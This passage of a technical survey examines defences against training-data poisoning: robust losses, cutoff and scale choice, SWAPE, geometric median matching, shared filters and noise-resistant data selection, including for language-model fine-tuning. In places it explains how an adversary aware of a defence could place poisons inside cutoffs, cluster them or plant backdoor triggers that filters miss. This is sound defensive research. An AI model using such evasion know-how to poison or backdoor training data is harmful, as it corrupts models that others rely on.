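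The cutoff of 0.5s is so strict that BayesClean would discard more than 60% of a clean dataset with normal noise, since only about 38% of examples would lie that close to their predictions. The published formula also doesn't match the description of a band. It compares |y| with |μ + 0.5s|, where y is the recorded value and μ the prediction, when it should compare |y − μ| with 0.5s. If y and μ were both −3 and s were 1, the formula would reject the example even though the prediction was exactly right.

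In the synthetic test, BayesClean still filtered out the poisoned examples at poisoning rates of 24% and 30%. On the real datasets, it did better than most other defences once more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. At lower rates, it did about as well as the others against attacks designed only to do damage. DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted set, also did well, except on the house-price data, where it had only eight trusted examples.

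BayesClean was less successful with neural networks. It chose the examples with a linear model even when the final model was a network, and the network often did worse with the defences than without them. The attacker also didn't know about BayesClean. If the fitted line has barely moved from the clean line, a poison one standard deviation from the clean line falls outside a band of half a standard deviation. An attacker who knew the cutoff could put the poisons inside the band and use more of them.

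### Learning a weight for every example

Nojavan, Moon and Ahn (2026), in *A Nonconvex Framework for Joint Sparse Sample Weighting and Parameter Estimation*, propose a method called SWAPE that learns the model and the example weights together. It minimises

Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ + γ · Σ ρ(wᵢ)

plus an optional penalty on the model's coefficients. Here ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss of example i, and ρ is a penalty that is zero when the weight is 1, so the method pays a price for ignoring an example. Larger values of γ make that price higher.

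In the regression experiments, the penalty for weights between 0 and 1 was

ρ(w) = (1 − w) − (1 − w)²/6

For a fixed model, an example's total contribution to the objective is a concave function of its weight, so it is smallest at one end of the weight's range. This contribution is ℓ if the example is kept and 5γ/6 if it is dropped. By the duality described earlier, SWAPE therefore minimises a truncated squared loss.

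SWAPE doesn't always find the minimum, because it changes the weights gradually as it alternates between fitting and reweighting. An example with full weight keeps it until its loss exceeds γ, while one with zero weight regains weight only when its loss falls below 2γ/3. Between those values, an example can stay at full or zero weight, depending on its starting weight. Nojavan and colleagues prove that the objective never rises from one round to the next. They also prove that, under some conditions, the algorithm approaches a point where no small change would improve the objective, but not that this point is the minimum.

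To choose γ, SWAPE leaves out each example in turn, predicts it from the rest, and picks the value with the lowest median squared error. The median ignores the worst half of the errors, so the developer doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned. But if 40% of the examples are poisons consistent with each other, a model that fits them needs to fit only another 10% of the data to have a low median error.

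### Shifted values and clusters

Nojavan and colleagues tested SWAPE on datasets of 600 examples with six inputs. The noise had a variance of 1, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 1 on new data. In one test, they added about 5 to the recorded values of some examples without changing their inputs. In another, they also moved the inputs of those examples into one small region inside the clean data. The table gives the average error on clean test data over 200 datasets.

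| Method | Shifted values, 20% | 30% | 40% | One cluster, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.00 | 3.20 | 4.87 | 2.50 | 3.61 | 4.69 |
| Absolute loss | 1.13 | 1.35 | 2.11 | 1.53 | 3.46 | 6.46 |
| Huber loss | 1.19 | 1.96 | 4.44 | 1.85 | 3.72 | 5.52 |
| Least trimmed squares | 1.02 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 1.10 | 4.28 | 9.26 |
| SWAPE | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 3.01 | 8.83 |

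SWAPE handled the shifted values almost perfectly. At 40% contamination, it kept 54% of the data and gave zero weight to 99% of the bad examples. On clean data, it kept only half the examples, but its error was 1.02, compared with 1.01 for least squares.

Two of its competitors could probably have done better with other settings. Least trimmed squares always kept 75% of the data, so at 40% contamination at least a fifth of the kept examples had to be bad. Huber loss ran with the default settings of a standard software library, whose version scales the threshold to an estimate of the residuals' spread. The shifted values inflate that estimate, which is probably why Huber loss did so much worse than absolute loss at 40% contamination.

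With 40% of the data in one cluster, the results were reversed. Least squares had the lowest error, and SWAPE and least trimmed squares had the highest. SWAPE discarded 39% of the data, almost exactly the right amount, but it caught only about a fifth of the bad examples and removed about half of the clean ones.

A cluster is harder to resist because the model can fit it by tilting towards one small region while staying close to many clean examples elsewhere, just as the line through (6, 12) stayed fairly close to the clean points near the origin. To fit shifted values across the whole range of inputs, the model would have to move away from nearly all the clean examples.

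At 30% contamination, SWAPE's error with one cluster varied widely, averaging 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.6. On some datasets it removed most of the cluster, and on others it fit the cluster instead of the clean data. Moving the cluster further from the clean data, with a shift of 8 instead of 5, reduced the average error to 2.1. At 40%, the larger shift made the results worse, with an error of 12.4 for SWAPE and 10.4 for least squares.

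Splitting the bad examples into two clusters with opposite shifts made them less harmful. At 40% contamination and a shift of 5, SWAPE's error fell from 8.8 with one cluster to 4.1 with two. With a shift of 8, it fell from 12.4 to 2.5.

Nojavan and colleagues generated these clusters by a fixed recipe, without tailoring them to SWAPE or searching for the most harmful position. An adversary who knew the defence could do at least as much damage with the same number of examples, so SWAPE's failures are stronger evidence about its security than its successes are.

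SWAPE was also tested on classification, using small neural networks and two interlocking crescents of points. With 25% of the training labels flipped at random, test accuracy rose from 81.5% for ordinary training to 90.8% with SWAPE, and with 40% flipped, from 65.8% to 76.4%. But ordinary training with early stopping did nearly as well, reaching 89.2% and 76.1%. In a timing test with 35% of the labels flipped, early stopping took about one second and SWAPE nearly five minutes. Combining the two didn't help, because training ended before SWAPE's weights had moved away from 1.

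### Fake users in a film recommender

The test by Nojavan and colleagues that came closest to a deliberate attack used a subset of Netflix film ratings, with 1,622 users, 747 films and about 137,000 ratings. The underlying model, SLIM, scores a film for a user with a weighted sum of that user's ratings of other films. SWAPE added a separate weight for every combination of user and film.

In a bandwagon attack, fake users give top ratings to the films they want to promote, and also to already popular films so that they resemble ordinary users. Here the fake users promoted 20 films and made up 5% or 10% of all users. They followed a standard pattern that took no account of SWAPE.

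Ordinary SLIM put at least one promoted film in the top five recommendations of 3.7% of users with 5% fake users, and 6.7% with 10%. With SWAPE, the figure was zero in both cases. A version of SLIM with trimming also came close to zero, but its recommendations were much worse. With 10% fake users, SWAPE's top five included a film that the user had rated highly in the held-out data for 51% of users, compared with 45% for ordinary SLIM and 22% for the trimmed version. SWAPE also coped well with random errors. When 30% of the ratings changed at random, its success rate fell from 48.1% to 47.8%, while SLIM's fell from 40.2% to 37.0%.

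Resistance to the attack may not be the only reason for this good result. SLIM and SWAPE treat a missing rating as zero. In the 10% attack, at least 160 fake users gave each promoted film a 5, while an average film had only about 145 genuine ratings in the training data. The fake ratings could therefore outnumber the genuine ones, but more than a thousand zeros outnumbered both. That makes it easy for SWAPE to discard the fake ratings as outliers, and it may discard genuine ratings of less popular films for the same reason. A system that rarely recommended less popular films would also keep the promoted ones out of the top five, and in this test that would look the same as successfully detecting the fake users.

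## What does a robust loss cost, and how is its cutoff set?

A robust loss reduces the influence of every example that fits badly, including clean ones, so on clean data it usually gives a less precise model than the ordinary loss. Statisticians measure this drop in precision with efficiency, the variance of the best available estimate divided by the variance of the robust one. When the noise is normally distributed, least squares gives the best estimate. A robust fit with 95% efficiency needs about 5% more data to match its precision, and one with 50% efficiency needs twice as much data.

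### The usual cutoffs

According to Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, the variance of a robust fit in large samples is proportional to

(average of ψ(r)²) / (average of ψ′(r))²

Statisticians usually pick the cutoff that keeps this variance within about 5% of that of least squares under normal noise. *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase* (Koller and Mächler, 2024) lists this cutoff, in units of the noise's standard deviation, as 1.345 for Huber loss, 4.685 for the biweight and 2.11 for Welsch loss. *Robust regression for mixed Poisson-Gaussian model* (2016) gives 2.795 for truncated squared loss.

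These figures come from a calculation with no contamination. To see what they mean under attack, suppose that the model is a single number, the clean values have a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the data are poisons far above the rest. Under Huber loss with k = 1.345, about 82% of the clean values lie within the threshold, and only these pull harder as the estimate moves. The estimate therefore settles at a shift m where

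0.1 × 1.345 = 0.9 × 0.82 × m

which gives m = 0.18. The same calculation for other thresholds shows the cost of a cutoff that is too tight or too loose.

| Huber threshold | Efficiency on clean data | Shift from 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the median) | 64% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.15 |
| 1.345 | 95% | 0.18 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 0.33 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 1.11 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.345 to near zero reduces efficiency by about a third and the shift by less than a quarter. Raising it from 1.345 to 3 adds only five points of efficiency and nearly doubles the shift.

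The biweight gives no weight to such distant poisons, so its cutoff matters most for poisons with moderate residuals. With a cutoff of 4.685, a poison has the most influence at a residual of 2.1 standard deviations, where its weight is still 0.64. About one clean example in 28 has a residual at least that large, so the poison would not look unusual.

A much tighter biweight loses a lot of efficiency. Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression*, compare several versions, including S-estimates, which choose the coefficients that minimize a robust measure of the residuals' spread. A biweight S-estimate with a breakdown point of 50% has an efficiency of only 28.7%. Raising its efficiency to 95% lowers the breakdown point to 12%.

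MM-estimation avoids this choice by using two cutoffs, about 1.56 to measure the spread and 4.68 for the final fit. It has a breakdown point of 50% and an efficiency of 95%, but its worst-case error under contamination is larger than that of the inefficient S-estimate. The constrained M-estimate can reach 61.1% efficiency without increasing the worst-case error. These efficiencies assume normal noise. With Cauchy noise, which often produces extreme values, the S-estimate has a lower variance than the MM-estimate (1.06 against 1.31).

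### When poison changes the scale

A cutoff of 4.685 standard deviations is useful only if the developer knows the standard deviation of the clean noise. If the developer estimates it from the poisoned data, the poisoned examples can inflate the estimate and so widen the cutoff.

This happens in the earlier example, with clean values from 9.8 to 10.2 and a poisoned value of 100. The ordinary standard deviation of the six values is 36.7, which puts the biweight's cutoff at 172. The poisoned value is well within that cutoff, so the estimate is 19.9 instead of 10.0.

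A common alternative, described by Fox and Weisberg, is to divide the median absolute residual by 0.6745, so that the result equals the standard deviation when the noise is normal. For the six numbers, measured from their median, the scale is then 0.22 and the cutoff is 1.04, and the biweight gives the poison no weight. Even so, this one poison raises the scale by half, from 0.15 to 0.22.

The inflation grows with the amount of poison. Suppose the clean noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the fit has not moved, and every poison has a residual larger than the median. The estimated scale is then 1.13 with 10% poison, 1.32 with 20% and 2.05 with 40%. At 40%, the biweight's cutoff is 9.6 standard deviations, and the strongest pull each poison can exert has doubled. Moderate poisons are enough to do this, because a residual of 1.4 standard deviations inflates the median as much as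 a residual of a million.

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* proves that this error does not disappear with more data. The median absolute residual stays bounded as long as more than half the data are clean, while the interquartile range, another common measure of spread, requires more than three quarters to be clean. Both typically overestimate the clean noise. For a redescending loss, an overestimate makes a complete breakdown less likely but lets moderate poisons influence the fit more. An underestimate is more dangerous because fewer poisons are then needed to take control of the fit. An adversary can cause an underestimate by adding examples that fit perfectly. If these make up 20% of the data, the estimated scale falls from 1 to 0.72.

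A developer can't choose the scale σ and the coefficients together just by minimising the total of ρ(r/σ), because a larger σ never increases that total and the best σ would be infinite. *Scale calibration for high-dimensional robust regression* (Loh, 2018) describes Huber's correction, which adds a penalty proportional to σ. The right size for the penalty depends on the distribution of the noise, which the developer doesn't know.

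Loh instead fits the model at a series of guesses for the noise level, each twice the last, with a Huber threshold of three times the guess. If a guess is high enough, the fit's error has a theoretical limit proportional to the guess, so all fits with high enough guesses must agree with one another to within their limits. The method picks the smallest guess whose fit agrees this closely with the fits for all larger guesses. The resulting error limit is at most six times what it would be if the noise level were known.

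This guarantee requires noise that is symmetric and independent of the inputs, but poisoned examples need not meet either condition. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) adds that the method must start with rough upper and lower limits on the noise, and that its usefulness depends on how precise the constants in the theory are.

### How much to discard

A developer who trims a fixed fraction has to guess the contamination rate instead. Suppose 10% of the data are poisoned. If the developer discards 5%, poisons make up at least 5.3% of what remains. Discarding 20% might remove all the poisons, but it also removes at least 11% of the clean examples.

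Discarding those clean examples lowers the fit's efficiency by more than their share of the dataset. With normal noise and a large dataset, the efficiency of the fit with the lowest trimmed loss equals the kept examples' share of the total squared noise. The discarded examples have the largest residuals, so they account for much of that total.

| Clean data discarded | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
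| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 7% |

Discarding the worst-fitting 5% of examples lowers efficiency by 28%, compared with only 5% for discarding the same number at random, because the examples farthest from the current fit are also the ones that would correct it most. A developer can recover much of the lost efficiency by using the trimmed fit only as a starting point for a biweight fit with a wider cutoff, as in MM-estimation.

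Test error may not reveal this drawback, because most of that error is noise that no model could predict. For example, SWAPE discarded half of a clean dataset and still had almost the same test error as least squares.

Smooth losses also depend on the contamination rate, though less obviously. In the guarantee that Hammouda and colleagues prove for Welsch loss, the recommended cutoff falls as the number of poisons rises. If we assume only that the noise has finite variance, quadrupling the number of poisons roughly halves the cutoff.

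*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) offers a general way to avoid guessing the corruption rate. It works with any estimator whose error has a known limit when the assumed rate is at least the true one. The developer runs the estimator at many assumed rates and picks the lowest rate whose answer is compatible with the answers at all higher rates, much as in Loh's method.

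| Assumed rate | Estimate | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.5 | 4 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 10.2 | 1 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 0.5 |

The last two estimates differ by 2.8, but if both error limits held, they could differ by at most 1.5. The method therefore rejects 5% and picks 10%. In general, the chosen estimate is compatible with the one at the true rate, so the two differ by at most twice the true rate's error limit. The estimate at the true rate may be off by up to that limit, so the total error is at most three times the limit.

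Jain and colleagues prove this for estimating a distribution or its parameters, and leave regression and gradient descent as open problems. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* addresses regression.

The 2025 paper describes a relative of Huber's method and explains that a suitable penalty on each example's estimated corruption removes the need to know the number of outliers.

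### Cross-validation on poisoned data

In cross-validation, the developer splits the data into parts, fits the model to all but one, measures its errors on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The developer does this for each candidate setting and chooses the one with the smallest error.

If the left-out data contain poison, the usual mean squared error can be lower for the wrong model than for the correct one. This happens when the left-out data are the earlier six clean examples on the line y = x and the four poisons at (6, 12). The correct line misses each poison by 6, so its mean squared error is 14.4. The line of slope 2 passes through the poisons and has a mean squared error of 9.1. The median absolute error ranks the two lines correctly in this example, at 0 for the correct line and 1.5 for the line of slope 2.

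Kepplinger and Wei (2022), in *Stable and Robust Hyper-Parameter Selection Via Robust Information Sharing Cross-Validation*, explain why a robust error measure isn't enough for choosing the strength of a penalty on the coefficients when the loss is non-convex. The total loss has several local minima, and a small change in the penalty can change which one is lowest. In one of their examples, the best coefficient jumps from about 100 to about 0.5 as the penalty passes 0.003. Leaving out part of the data, as cross-validation does, can also change which minimum is lowest. Cross-validation then scores a model partly on the errors of unrelated models, and enough of those errors can distort even a median.

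Robust Information Sharing keeps up to 40 local minima from the full dataset instead of only the lowest. Each time it leaves out part of the data, it starts the search from those minima. It then pairs each full-data model with the new model whose example weights are most similar, so that the outliers in the two models match as closely as possible. To score a full-data model, it takes the paired models' errors on the left-out examples and multiplies each error by the weight the full-data model gives that example.

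Kepplinger and Wei tested the new method on data from 37 heart-transplant patients, predicting the narrowing of an artery from 81 groups of proteins. Two penalties scored about equally under ordinary cross-validation, although one gave a model with 18 protein groups and the other a model with only 7. The new method identified a single narrow range of penalties and ran about 25% faster. On two other datasets, it improved prediction by about 3%. In simulations where 30% of the examples followed other models, it did better in most runs, though the gain was sometimes negligible when the noise was normally distributed.

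The weighted score offers some protection when the left-out data are poisoned too. A model that fits the poisoned examples gives them high weights, so predicting them well improves its score. But an S-estimate with a breakdown point of 40% can give zero weight to at most 40% of the examples. If fewer than 40% are poisoned, many clean examples must keep some weight, and a false model's bad predictions for them worsen its score.

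This protection is weaker when the false model stays close to most of the clean examples, which can happen when the poisons cluster in one small region. It doesn't help against a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor predicts clean examples well. The simulated contamination followed a fixed procedure, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an adversary who knew about it.

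With a convex loss, the developer can set the cutoff without held-out data. In *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator*, Bellec and Koriyama (2023) use the training set to estimate the error on new data, then choose the cutoff that minimises this estimate. They prove that this gives the lowest error of any cutoff in the range considered, but they assume normally distributed inputs and heavy-tailed noise, not deliberate poisoning.

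### Rare and hard examples

Sometimes no cutoff can reliably separate poison from genuine rare examples, because the two look identical. Jain and colleagues give a case in which 90% of the values are 0 and the other 10% are all one larger number, say 21. The true mean is 2.1 if every value is genuine, but 0 if an adversary planted the 21s. The dataset is the same either way, so a developer who knows neither the contamination rate nor the spread of the clean data cannot tell which mean is correct.

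Fox and Weisberg show that down-weighting can reduce the influence of unusual but real cases. Their model predicts the prestige of 45 occupations from income and education levels. Ministers and railroad conductors fit the model badly and get some of the smallest weights. The coefficient for income is 0.60 with least squares, 0.70 with Huber loss and 0.78 with the biweight. Removing the two occupations raises it to 0.87, and the biweight produces more than two thirds of that increase. The new coefficient may describe the other 43 occupations better, but ministers and conductors are not errors in the data.

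A robust loss can also stop a model from learning about a group that it could easily have fitted. Suppose the model is y = a + b·g, where g is 1 for a group that makes up 5% of the data and 0 for everyone else. The majority's values are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the group's are centred on 10. Least squares finds a = 0 and b = 10, which fits both the majority and the group. If we instead minimise a biweight loss, starting from the overall median with b = 0, every member of the group gets a weight of zero, so b stays at 0 and the model never learns that the group is different.

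If g instead marks a trigger an adversary planted, b = 10 is a backdoor, and the same search excludes it. Starting from least squares would bring back the backdoor, just as it would the genuine group. The residuals are identical in the two cases, so the developer needs other information to tell them apart.

One possible remedy is to set a separate cutoff, or trimming fraction, for each known group. This stops the majority from determining what counts as unusual, but it makes small groups easier to attack. An adversary needs only 40 poisons to match a group of 40 clean examples, however large the rest of the dataset is. A similar conflict between robustness and diversity arises when a developer selects a small subset to represent the whole dataset.

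Fox and Weisberg plot the final weights and label the cases with the lowest ones so that a person can inspect them. They also advise against estimates with very high breakdown points unless the developer is confident in the model, because these estimates can hide that the model is wrong. Their example has 45 occupations, so inspecting every low-weight case is easy, but it would be hard with billions of web pages.

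## Can a robust objective pick a representative subset?

Discarding the examples that fit worst also removes rare and difficult ones, which matters more when a developer keeps only a small part of the dataset. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025) compared simple selection rules on CIFAR-10, each keeping a fifth of the images. With clean labels, a classifier trained on the most unusual images, those farthest from the centre of the data, reached 86.1% accuracy, and one trained on the closest images reached 84.2%. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 51.4% with the farthest images and 70.5% with the closest.

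A developer can avoid choosing between these rules by judging the subset as a whole and looking for one whose summary is close to the full dataset's. The residual is then the distance between the two summaries instead of a prediction error.

### Matching an average

Most methods of this kind start with an encoder, a trained network that turns each example into a list of numbers called an embedding. The developer computes the mean embedding μ of the dataset and looks for k examples whose mean embedding is as close to μ as possible. Finding the best k examples is NP-hard, so practical methods pick them one at a time.

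Kernel herding, a method from 2010, does this with a running vector θ that starts at μ. At each step it picks the example whose embedding x has the largest inner product with θ, then updates the vector:

θ ← θ + μ − x

After t picks, θ equals (t + 1)μ minus the sum of the picked embeddings, so it points towards features that are underrepresented in the subset. Examples similar to those already picked get low scores, which keeps the subset varied. Under suitable conditions, the distance between the subset's mean and μ shrinks like 1/k, compared with 1/√k for a random subset.

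Gradient matching applies the same idea to training. The summary is the average gradient, and the developer wants a small weighted subset that would update the model in the same direction as the full dataset.

These methods rely on the mean, which has a breakdown point of zero, so one extreme example can make the developer search for a subset that matches the wrong target.

### Replacing the mean with the geometric median

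Geometric Median Matching, the method that Acharya and colleagues propose, changes only the target. It replaces the mean with the geometric median g, the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the data:

g = the z that minimises ‖x₁ − z‖ + ‖x₂ − z‖ + … + ‖xₙ − z‖

This is the absolute loss extended to many dimensions, so every example pulls on z with strength 1, however far away it is. Iteratively reweighted least squares is the usual way to compute g, and it weights each example by one over its distance from z.

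For example, take four clean embeddings at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a poisoned one at (100, 0). The mean is (20, 0), while the geometric median is about (0.62, 0). Moving the poisoned embedding to (1,000,000, 0) would shift the mean to (200,000, 0) but would not change the geometric median.

The breakdown point is one half. If z were very far from the clean data, every clean example would pull it back in nearly the same direction with strength 1, and each poison could pull it away with strength at most 1. So z can't stay there as long as the clean examples outnumber the poisons.

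The method then runs the herding procedure with g in place of μ. The procedure can still pick poisons even if the target is accurate, because a long embedding can have a large inner product with θ even when it is far from the target. In the example, θ starts at (0.62, 0). The poison scores 62 and the best clean example scores 0.62, so the procedure picks the poison first.

Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 copies of each of these five points. The method picks one poisoned example, then 61 clean examples from the left side to bring the subset's mean back to the target, and then another poisoned example. The share of poison falls from 20% to about 1.6%, but the subset contains no clean examples from the right side, even though its mean is almost exactly on target.

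### What the theorem guarantees

Acharya and colleagues prove that the subset's mean approaches g at a rate of 1/k. They assume that no embedding is longer than a fixed limit, and the error bound grows with that limit. An encoder that scales every embedding to the same length would prevent the problem in the last example. It would also limit how far one poisoned example could move an ordinary mean, so the geometric median would have less of an advantage.

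The proof also assumes that the method can pick the same example repeatedly, while the published algorithm removes each example after picking it. The 1/k rate therefore can't hold when the developer keeps nearly all of the poisoned dataset, because the subset must then have almost the same mean as that dataset.

The other part of the theorem limits the distance between g and the clean mean. With G clean examples and B poisoned ones, the squared distance is at most

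8 · (G/(G − B))² · σ²

plus a small term for computing g only approximately. Here σ² is the average squared distance of a clean example from the clean mean. Adding examples to the subset doesn't reduce this error.

| Share of data poisoned | Largest distance allowed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8σ |
| 20% | 3.8σ |
| 40% | 8.5σ |

These limits are loose. A typical clean example lies about σ from the clean mean, so even a subset of copies of one such example would satisfy the bound. The theorem rules out unlimited error but doesn't guarantee a representative subset.

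Two datasets can also have the same mean embedding but different distributions. If half the embeddings are −1 and half are 1, the mean is 0, the same as if every embedding were 0. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the subset resembles the clean data as a whole, but they assume an embedding in which different distributions always have different means. An ordinary finite list of features can't meet that condition.

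### Corrupted images, wrong labels and adversarial attacks

Acharya and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. In the image tests, they damaged some images with noise, blur, fog, blocked patches or reduced resolution. In the label tests, they replaced labels at random. In the attack tests, they altered images, using many small steps or a single one, so that an already trained classifier would misclassify them. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 after training on 20% of the images.

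| Corruption | Random subset | Kernel herding | Geometric Median Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 48.4% | 55.9% |
| 20% of images damaged | 41.0% | 44.4% | 47.1% |
| 20% of labels wrong | 34.5% | 42.3% | 52.6% |
| 35% of labels wrong | 24.5% | 29.4% | 43.3% |
| Multi-step attack | 43.2% | 40.2% | 45.4% |
| Single-step attack | 44.2% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The new method's strongest results are for wrong labels. With 35% of labels wrong and 30% of images kept, it reached 58.4%, while the best of the other eight methods reached 38.0%. A randomly mislabelled image usually looks unlike the other images in its supposed class, so its embedding tends to lie far from theirs.

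The image results are harder to attribute to robustness. The new method beat herding by 7.5 percentage points on clean data but by only 2.7 when a fifth of the images were damaged, so some of its advantage must come from something other than resisting corruption. Selection also didn't improve on using all the data. Training on the full dataset, damaged images included, gave 74.9%, slightly more than the 74.6% from the best 80% subset. The benefit of these subsets is that training on them takes less compute.

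The margin was smallest against the multi-step attack. With 30% of the images kept, a random subset did better than Geometric Median Matching, 52.9% to 51.8%. The attacks were also designed to fool a finished classifier, whereas a poisoner would try to get images selected or to change what a new model learns from them.

### Poisons with ordinary embeddings

In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, poisoned examples at an ordinary distance from the centre shift the mean by ε√d and the geometric median by about the same amount. With 1% poison, the shift is about 1, far below the theorem's limit of 286.

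The selection step makes this worse at first. The target and θ now both point slightly towards the poisons. A poison's inner product with θ is about 100, while a typical clean example's is about 1 in magnitude, so the first pick is again a poison. The subset's mean can match the shifted target only if the subset contains either roughly 1% poisons or clean examples that lean in the same direction.

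Some clean-label attacks give poisons nearly the same embeddings as clean images, which makes them even harder to exclude. If poisons and clean examples have the same distribution of embeddings, no method that uses only embeddings can exclude poisons better than chance. Suppose 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the developer keeps 5,000. The subset will contain about 25 poisons, as many as a random subset would, and its mean can still match the clean mean perfectly.

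An adversary who knows the encoder may even be able to get poisons selected first. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the target has length 0.8, and several poisons point in exactly the target's direction. No clean example can score higher than these poisons while θ also points in that direction, as it does for the first four picks. In a subset of ten images per class, one of the sizes that Acharya and colleagues tested, those four picks would be 40% of the images selected for that class.

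The experiments don't include any of these cases. In the illustration with handwritten digits, CLIP, a public encoder trained on images and captions, clearly separated the clean images from the corrupted ones. This separation makes selection easier, but it only shows that CLIP can recognise noise and missing patches. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or poorly calibrated encoder may make the method less effective.

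### One filter for many learners

The developer discussed so far selects data for one model, but the publisher of a public dataset has to filter it for many users, who may train very different models. In *LARP*, Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025) call this problem learner-agnostic robust prefiltering. They judge a filter by its worst result across a specified set of learners, meaning the training methods that will use the filtered data.

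Some learners differ too much for any single filter to protect them all. Minchev and colleagues construct a case in which the clean data are fair coin flips. One filter lets the best learner achieve an error proportional to ε², but under every filter, at least one learner's error stays above a constant.

They also prove a positive result for estimating the mean of normally distributed data. The learners all use Huber loss, each with its own threshold, and the filter removes values in the tails. If less than two sevenths of the data is contaminated, every learner's squared error is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the usual error from contamination and limited data. The second is the square of the largest Huber threshold among the learners, so one learner with a large threshold weakens the guarantee for all of them.

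This result is little evidence that filtering helps. A Huber estimate is never farther from the median than its threshold. If it were, at least half the values would pull it back toward the median at full strength, and the rest couldn't outweigh them. The median already has a small error at these contamination rates, so a bound of the same form holds without a filter.

The experiments give more direct evidence about how sharing a filter affects error. Minchev and colleagues trained many models on CIFAR-10 and on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. On Adult, they used seven types of model, each in a robust and a brittle version. They measured how much each model's error rose when it had to use a shared filter instead of the best filter for that model alone.

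The average increase was statistically significant in every setting and depended most on how varied the learners were. Robust models did best with little filtering, while brittle ones needed a lot. More contamination generally made the increase larger, although very heavy label noise sometimes seemed to make it smaller. Dataset size had little effect.

The filter also had to remove opposite ends of the loss ranking for different kinds of corruption. In one experiment, 30% of the labels were randomly corrupted, and removing the quarter of the data with the highest loss eliminated more than 75% of the corrupted examples. In another, images in three classes had a small coloured patch that revealed their label. Models learned this shortcut quickly, so the filter had to remove the examples with the *lowest* loss. A robust loss would have given those examples nearly full weight. A publisher who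 doesn't know which kind of corruption is present can't tell whether to remove the examples with the highest or lowest loss.

Sharing a filter can still make economic sense. If 14 users each filter the dataset themselves, they pay for the work 14 times. If they share a filter, they pay once, which is worthwhile if the 13 payments they save are worth more than the accuracy they lose in total. Minchev and colleagues prove that the cost can then be divided fairly, and that sharing is more favourable for large datasets because filtering them costs more. Their calculation doesn't include an adversary, who might find it easier to study one widely used filter than 14 private ones.

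### Down-weighting unusual regions

Other methods for choosing a small representative subset, or coreset, measure how well the subset covers the dataset. One standard measure, facility location, adds up each example's similarity to the selected example most like it. *SubZeroCore* (Moser, Nauen and colleagues, 2025) adds a weight that reduces the value of selecting examples from unusually sparse or crowded regions.

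To compute the weight, they find the distance r from each example to its Kth nearest neighbour. If m is the average of these distances and s is their standard deviation, the weight is

exp(−(r − m)²/(2s²))

This is the same curve as the weight under Welsch loss, with the spacing between examples in place of the prediction error. An isolated example gets little weight. When selection runs separately within each class, a mislabelled image should often be isolated and therefore get little weight.

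Moser and colleagues tested SubZeroCore on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to random wrong classes. They compared each method's accuracy with its accuracy on clean data. By this measure, SubZeroCore was among the top three methods and did better than plain facility location. The other two top methods need information from training a model, while SubZeroCore needed no training and took about a minute.

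The wrong labels in this test were random, so it doesn't show what an adversary who knew the method could achieve, although Moser and colleagues describe it as data poisoning. One weakness of the weight that such an adversary might use is that m and s are an ordinary mean and standard deviation, so one extreme example can distort them. Suppose 999 examples have a spacing of about 1 and one has a spacing of 1,000. That example gets almost no weight, but it raises s to about 32, so another outlier with a spacing of 10 would get a weight of 0.97. This is possible only if the embeddings can be that far apart.

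Second, an attacker can control the spacing between a few poisons. The experiments used K = 3 nearest neighbours when the developer kept 30% of CIFAR-10. Four poisons near one another would then be each other's three nearest neighbours, and the attacker could space them to look like an ordinary region of the data.

### When an example helps set its own target

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient matching also favours noisy examples when a developer selects examples within each training batch, because each example's gradient is part of the average it is supposed to match.

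Suppose a batch contains four clean examples with gradient (1, 0) and one corrupted example with gradient (0, 10). The average gradient is (0.8, 2). A fifth of the corrupted gradient is 0.8 away from this average, while no multiple of a clean gradient is closer than 2. If the developer can keep only one example, the matching method therefore keeps the corrupted one.

The reason is clearer if we score each gradient's agreement with the batch by its average inner product with all five gradients. A clean example scores 0.8 and the corrupted one scores 20, but the corrupted example's entire score comes from its gradient's inner product with itself. Chen and colleagues remove this term by comparing each example only with the others, so the clean examples score 0.75 and the corrupted one scores 0.

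A method called LOOM uses this leave-one-out correction. It was tested by fine-tuning language models on four tasks, selecting up to 64 of 128 examples at each step. Compared with training on the full batch, LOOM raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.5% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Putting self-agreement back into the target, with everything else unchanged, lowered Llama's average accuracy by 2.8 points.

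Chen and colleagues also replaced 20% of the responses in the training data with responses to other prompts. The table shows the share of corrupted examples in each method's selection.

| Method | Corrupted share of selection |
|---|---|
| Highest loss | 43.6% |
| CRAIG (gradient matching) | 29.8% |
| GradMatch (gradient matching) | 27.5% |
| GREATS (uses held-out examples) | 9.8% |
| LOOM | 3.6% |

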